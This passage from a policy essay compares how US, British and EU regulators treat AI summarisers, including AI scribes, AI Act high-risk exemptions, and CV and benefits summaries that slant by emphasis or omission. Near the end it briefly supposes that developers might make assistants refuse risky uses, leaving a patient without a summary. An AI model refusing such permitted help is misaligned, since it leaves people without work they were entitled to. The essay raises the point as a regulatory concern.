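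Goodman and Morgan also expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed before, whereas Covington sees no fundamental deregulation. They disagree partly because they have different products in mind. The single-recommendation policy matters for a tool that suggests one diagnosis but hardly affects one that only summarises notes. The 2024 article itself accepted that the FDA lacks clear authority over most summarising models unless Congress changes the law, so new guidance could not have closed the whole gap.

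### AI scribes in Britain

AI scribes, which British officials call ambient voice technology, record a consultation and write it up. In April 2025, NHS England advised that scribes that only transcribe were probably not medical devices, but that those using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* instead refers readers to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain and has taken a different view.

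According to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, summarising a consultation is not in itself a medical purpose. Several of its examples show where the line falls:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to edit | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the consultation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation | No |
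| Works exactly like the first product, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Offers "generated insights" with the summary, such as possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses, with little or no reasoning | Yes |

The makers of the products that fall outside the medical device rules don't intend them to add anything to the source. The MHRA describes the plain summariser as not intended to give information "beyond what was discussed during the encounter", and the coding tool may not deduce a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. This is close to a test of faithfulness, and it involves a comparison with a source, which the financial tests for advice do not.

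But the test depends on what the maker intends, not on what the software writes. The MHRA accepts that generative AI will sometimes invent things, and says that unintended outputs don't inherently create a new intended purpose. A scribe that adds "fever" to a consultation summary by mistake would therefore remain outside the device rules. Makers should design their products to behave as described, and consider what a reasonable user would expect from them. The guidance doesn't specify how often a scribe could add an unprompted diagnosis before its maker had to treat this as a function. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop that covered detecting such drift, among other subjects.

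Omissions fit the test even less well. A scribe that left out a patient's remark about stomach pain would have added nothing to the conversation, but the omission could still change what the next doctor prescribes.

Like ESMA, the European financial regulator, the MHRA gives little weight to disclaimers. A notice that a product is "not for diagnosis" doesn't help if the maker claims or implies a medical use elsewhere. In the "generated insights" example, the maker says the product only summarises and warns that the insights don't replace traditional diagnosis. The product is still a device because the maker built and advertised the feature.

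Users can also make a scribe go beyond its intended purpose. NHS England warns that free-text instructions may do this even when the user doesn't mean them to, and it wants suppliers to add safeguards against suggested diagnoses. It also tells buyers to ask whether a product's summaries are extractive or abstractive. This doesn't determine the product's legal status, but it affects how easily a hospital's doctors can check a summary against the transcript.

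The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice technologies as medical devices*. The College calls scribes "inference machines", because they judge what is important enough to include, and argues that a summary which informs diagnosis or treatment is decision support "in all but name". It also dislikes that similar products could have different legal status depending on how their makers market them. The MHRA's own example of two identical scribes shows that this can happen.

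The College is right that selecting information involves judgement, and Rickman's comparison of care records for men and women showed how much can depend on it. The MHRA's position also has some logic. The agency compares a scribe to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts, where the notes may be useful for a decision even though the note-taking has no medical purpose. If producing a useful document made software a medical device, much office software would qualify.

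It is less obvious how much protection patients lose when a scribe isn't a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians says the earlier NHS rules required suppliers on the approved list to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so registration didn't mean that anyone independent had tested the summaries. Device makers do have to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator. Suppliers of scribes that aren't devices still have to meet an NHS clinical safety standard.

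Hospitals and their staff now carry more of the responsibility. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells trusts that users must review and approve anything a scribe generates before relying on it for care, and asks boards to consider automation bias. The trade association techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the clarity. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argue that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

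### The European Union's test

European law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but a court ruling sets out more clearly what software has to do to count as a medical device. France required software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to go through a national certification procedure, and the industry body Snitem challenged the requirement. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem*, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether such software was a medical device under EU law.

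The Court considered both the software's purpose and what it does with data. It held that software which uses a patient's data to detect "contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses" is a device "in respect of that function", as quoted in Kemp Little's *Standalone software caught by medical device regulation*. According to the law firm Andersen, the Court contrasted this with software that only archives, compiles and transmits data. A program that lists a patient's medicines would fall into the second group, but if it also flags that two of them are dangerous together, that function is a device.

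*Snitem* concerned an older directive. National authorities and the Commission have published non-binding guidance on the current regulation, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). According to Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025), the June 2025 revision made no substantive changes but refined the scope to include AI. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, an unofficial guide by rapath, describes software as a device if its maker intends a medical purpose and it does more than store, archive, losslessly compress or simply search data.

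Lossless compression shrinks a file so that a computer can restore every detail, but nobody can rebuild a record from its summary. AI summarisers therefore seem to do enough to data to satisfy that part of the test, so the argument would be about whether their purpose is medical. The Finnish regulator Fimea says in *Software* that this kind of decision almost always requires a case-by-case assessment, which is the maker's responsibility.

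The same additions to a summary can lead to different results in the three systems. Some entries below are inferences from the guidance and from *Snitem*, and all assume that a clinician reads the summary and that the decision isn't urgent.

| The software gives a clinician | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain summary of a consultation | Probably not a device | Not a device | Unsettled |
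| A summary with a list of possible treatments | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device | Probably a device |
| A summary with a warning that two of the patient's drugs interact | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Probably a device | Device, for that function |

The United States and the EU differ most over warnings about drug interactions. The FDA lists these notices among the functions that can fall outside its device rules, because a professional can check the basis for the notice and decide. In *Snitem*, the EU Court of Justice treated detecting interactions as one of the functions that made the software a device, even though doctors made the final decision. Britain still classifies devices by criteria from the directive the Court was interpreting, so the MHRA would probably agree with the Court.

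The EU's unsettled position already matters within the United Kingdom, because Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules and the MHRA's guidance on scribes doesn't apply there. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, from the law firm Bristows, suggests that the exclusion may reflect continuing uncertainty about how the EU will treat these products. A scribe that a hospital in Liverpool can buy as administrative software might therefore turn out to be a medical device in Belfast.

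## General-purpose systems and the question of purpose

A company that sells an AI scribe has to say what the scribe is for, and a regulator can hold the company to that. A chat assistant has no particular purpose. Someone may use it to summarise a chapter of a novel and, ten minutes later, a biopsy report. Rules based on intended use are hard to apply if the developer never chose a use.

This problem arises under the European Union's AI Act because the Act covers AI systems of every kind and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under EU safety law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, public benefits, asylum and the courts. Makers of high-risk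 systems must assess the risks, ensure accuracy and allow for human oversight.

Those duties have not started yet. They were postponed to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable for adopting a final version. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected the final version by the end of 2026.

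### When silence counts as a purpose

Article 3 of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for the ways people can be expected to use a system outside that purpose.

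Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's marketing promotes the excluded use. Suppose three companies sell chat assistants. The first advertises an assistant that can summarise any document and never mentions recruitment. The second bans recruitment in its terms of service, but its advertisements show a manager working through job applications. The third rules out recruitment everywhere, from its terms to its sales brochures. Only the third is likely to avoid the high-risk category.

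The Commission's treatment of the first company is a bold reading of the Act. Article 3 refers to what the provider specifies, and a provider that has never mentioned hiring has arguably not specified it. The Commission in effect treats a foreseeable use as intended unless the provider rules it out. If the Court accepts this reading, developers of chat assistants will have to either meet the high-risk duties or publish a long list of excluded uses.

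Excluding a use can also shift responsibility to someone else. Under Article 25, a firm that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for screening applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that involves. The original developer would normally have to give the firm information and technical access, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The firm may then be responsible for the accuracy of a model it can't inspect.

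The case is harder when a personnel manager pastes forty job applications into an ordinary chat window. The manager has used the assistant for something its developer excluded, but hasn't built or sold anything. The draft doesn't settle whether such use changes the system's intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a purpose on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it does one of four things:

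- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, for instance by correcting the grammar.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them.

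The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but has to record its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database.

All four exemptions are justified on the grounds that such systems don't "materially influence" a decision, which the Act's preamble explains as not affecting its substance and therefore not affecting its outcome. The European Commission wants a narrow reading. General information that supports an official's decision can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case can't. A chatbot may tell a benefits officer an applicant's age, for example, but one that answers legal questions about that applicant's claim is high-risk. A system doesn't become exempt just because a person signs off on its output. A provider also can't gain an exemption by splitting a system into harmless parts. If a summary feeds a second program that ranks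 people, the draft treats the two as one system.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

Some of these limits are hard for summarisers to meet. The Commission says that a system which labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. A summariser makes a similar judgement, without the labels, whenever it keeps one passage and drops another. In an asylum example, software that organises a case file is exempt only if it doesn't rank the material by importance or omit any of it, and every summary omits something. Even so, the Commission exempts several kinds of summariser.

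| What the system does | Position in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt | It only summarises, and the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Summarises an interview with a benefits applicant | Exempt | The official was present and can check it |
| Writes a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Exempt | It doesn't advise on next steps or suggest an outcome |
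| Does the same, but adds things the applicant didn't say, judges credibility or links the statements to the law | Not exempt | It goes beyond preparation |
| Summarises published decisions in a public database of case law | Exempt | It performs only narrow procedural tasks |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments from a court transcript | Possibly high-risk | The selection may be relevant to the judge's decision |
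| Turns a judgment into a plain summary for the press | Not on the list | It doesn't affect how the court decides the case |

The asylum example comes closest to a rule against unmarked judgements. It excludes added inferences, and a system can lose its exemption even for a correct addition. If an applicant describes threats from neighbours and the summary calls them "persecution", a legal term that matters for refugee status, the system has linked the statement to the law. Only the word "neutral" covers omissions, and the Commission doesn't explain how to test for neutrality.

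In the benefits examples, the exemption relies on the official to check the summary. Suppose a medical report states that a claimant can walk 200 metres on a good day and can't leave the house on a bad one, and the summary mentions only the good day. An official who reads the whole report will learn about the bad days, but one who uses the summary to decide which parts of the report are relevant may not. Officials may also miss errors when they do check, as the doctors did with the errors planted in AI drafts.

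The Commission is stricter about a system that flags possible fraud or inaccuracies in benefit applications. It considers such a system high-risk, even though an official takes over as soon as a file is flagged, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A summary that opened with "The applicant's two statements of income differ" could have the same consequences.

### Two applicants with the same gap

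Suppose two people apply for an accounting job. Both have eight years' experience, both have led a team, and both CVs show no work between 2021 and 2023 and give no reason. A summarising tool writes a sentence about each and ranks neither:

- Applicant A: "Eight years in accounts, most recently as a team leader."
- Applicant B: "Eight years in accounts, with an unexplained gap from 2021 to 2023."

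Both sentences are faithful to the CVs, but a recruiter who reads only these would probably rather interview A.

A tool sold for this purpose is within Annex III even though it doesn't rank candidates. The annex covers systems for analysing job applications and evaluating candidates, and the European Commission reads "evaluate" to include qualitative judgements. A system need only appreciably influence the decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise warns employers that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

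It is less clear whether the tool is exempt. According to the Commission, software that shows an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk category. Such software would show the gap in both CVs. By contrast, a background checker that can produce risk scores or alerts about "unexplained employment gaps" is high-risk and can't be exempt, because it profiles applicants. The sentence about B functions much like one of those alerts.

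But the classification depends on what the provider intended. If the provider designed the tool to highlight weaknesses, it is evaluating people from their personal data, which is profiling. If the provider asked the model for neutral summaries, and the model mentioned one gap and not the other by chance or habit, the provider can argue that evaluating people was never part of the tool's purpose. The same sentence about B could then come from a high-risk system or an exempt one. Britain's rules for AI scribes have the same weakness.

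National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. To do so, they would need evidence about the system's output, which the provider may not have. The assessment an exempt provider must keep has to describe the system's purpose, the exemption it relies on and why it doesn't profile anyone, but the draft doesn't require any test of what the system writes. An authority could run such a test by changing a single detail in a CV, as Rickman did with gender in care records, and counting how often the output differs.

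The asylum examples suggest a remedy. Software that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements can be exempt, but not if it judges which differences are significant. Similarly, a recruitment tool could write "2021 to 2023: no job listed" for everyone with a gap. "Unexplained" implies there should have been an explanation, and B may have been caring for a child.

### People who use an assistant for themselves

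Most Annex III uses concern decisions that institutions make about people, so the annex usually does not cover a person who consults an assistant about their own decision. The European Commission says that software that helps candidates tailor a CV, or ranks vacancies for them, is not high-risk, because the candidate starts and controls the process. The courts category also excludes tools for the parties to a case and their lawyers. The high-risk rules would therefore not protect the patient who asks for a summary of the back-pain trial, unless the assistant was itself a medical device that needed outside certification.

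For that patient, the developer's own promises and prohibitions matter more. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice and recommendations for consumers in fields such as health, law, finance and employment. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights in similar fields.

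These rules govern advice and decisions, and a request for a summary looks like neither. A recruiter could ask for summaries of A and B, make the final choice personally and still comply with every rule. The policies also mainly restrict what customers do with a model, and the customer is often the person least able to see that a summary contains advice.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, dealt with supplied text more directly. It allowed models to translate, paraphrase or summarise sensitive material that a user had pasted in, as long as the output added no new disallowed detail, instructions or analysis. The rule's purpose was to keep a summary of a dangerous text from becoming more dangerous than the original. It wouldn't have stopped a model from adding "unexplained gap", because that phrase is not disallowed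 content.

A disclaimer has a similar limitation. It may affect who is legally responsible, but it doesn't change the rest of the summary. If the tool added "Do not use this summary for hiring decisions" under the sentence about B, the recruiter would still believe that B had a gap and A did not.

### Declared purpose, foreseeable use or measured effect

If B loses an interview because of that sentence, one position is that responsibility should follow the declared purpose. The person who chooses a use generally knows the most about the stakes. An employer knows that it is filling a job and has to obey discrimination law, while the developer of a chat assistant has at most seen some pasted documents and a one-line request. The rule is also predictable, because companies know their duties before they release a product, and it spares people who only want to summarise novels from having to meet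 hiring rules.

The drawback is that a company can change its duties by changing its wording. Responsibility may also pass to someone who can't fulfil it. A café owner who pastes six applications for a waiter's job into a language model can't test the model and may not know there is anything to test.

Others would look at what people foreseeably do with a system. Developers can foresee that their assistants will be used to summarise medical research, because many physicians say they use AI for that. Only developers can change the model, so one correction by them can reach every user. These are strong reasons to make them test common uses, even uses their terms of service exclude. The Commission's treatment of broadly advertised assistants partly follows this approach, but it does not cover uses that developers consistently exclude. This rewards developers for publishing exclusions, even if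 many users ignore them.

Almost any use of a general-purpose assistant is foreseeable, so a developer held responsible for all of them might make its assistant refuse the risky ones. A patient with a biopsy report full of medical terms would then get no summary, which could easily be worse than a slightly slanted one.

The third position is that a system should be judged by the measured effect of its output. Article 6(3) already gives this some support, because whether a system materially influences decisions is partly a question of fact. Taken literally, it would require evidence that officials reach the same decisions with a summary as with the full file. This test would treat the sentence about B the same way whatever the provider called its product, and it could detect a harmful omission in a summary with no false statements.

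It would also be expensive. Suppose the tool's emphasis lowers an applicant's chance of an interview from 20% to 18%. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000.

A small council that buys a summariser for benefit claims could not manage 12,000 decisions, though a large employer might. An effect also isn't necessarily a fault, so someone would still have to compare the summary with its source.

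Testing an assistant's output is easier than testing its effect on decisions. A developer that knows people paste in job applications could give its model many pairs of CVs with the same gap and count how often the model mentions the gap in only one of them. This wouldn't show whether any recruiter changed their mind, but the developer could do it before release, without recruiting participants or declaring that the assistant is meant for hiring. It could run similar tests on benefit files and medical reports. It seems reasonable to ask the company that built an assistant to run such tests for its known uses, and a café owner with six applications can't run them instead.
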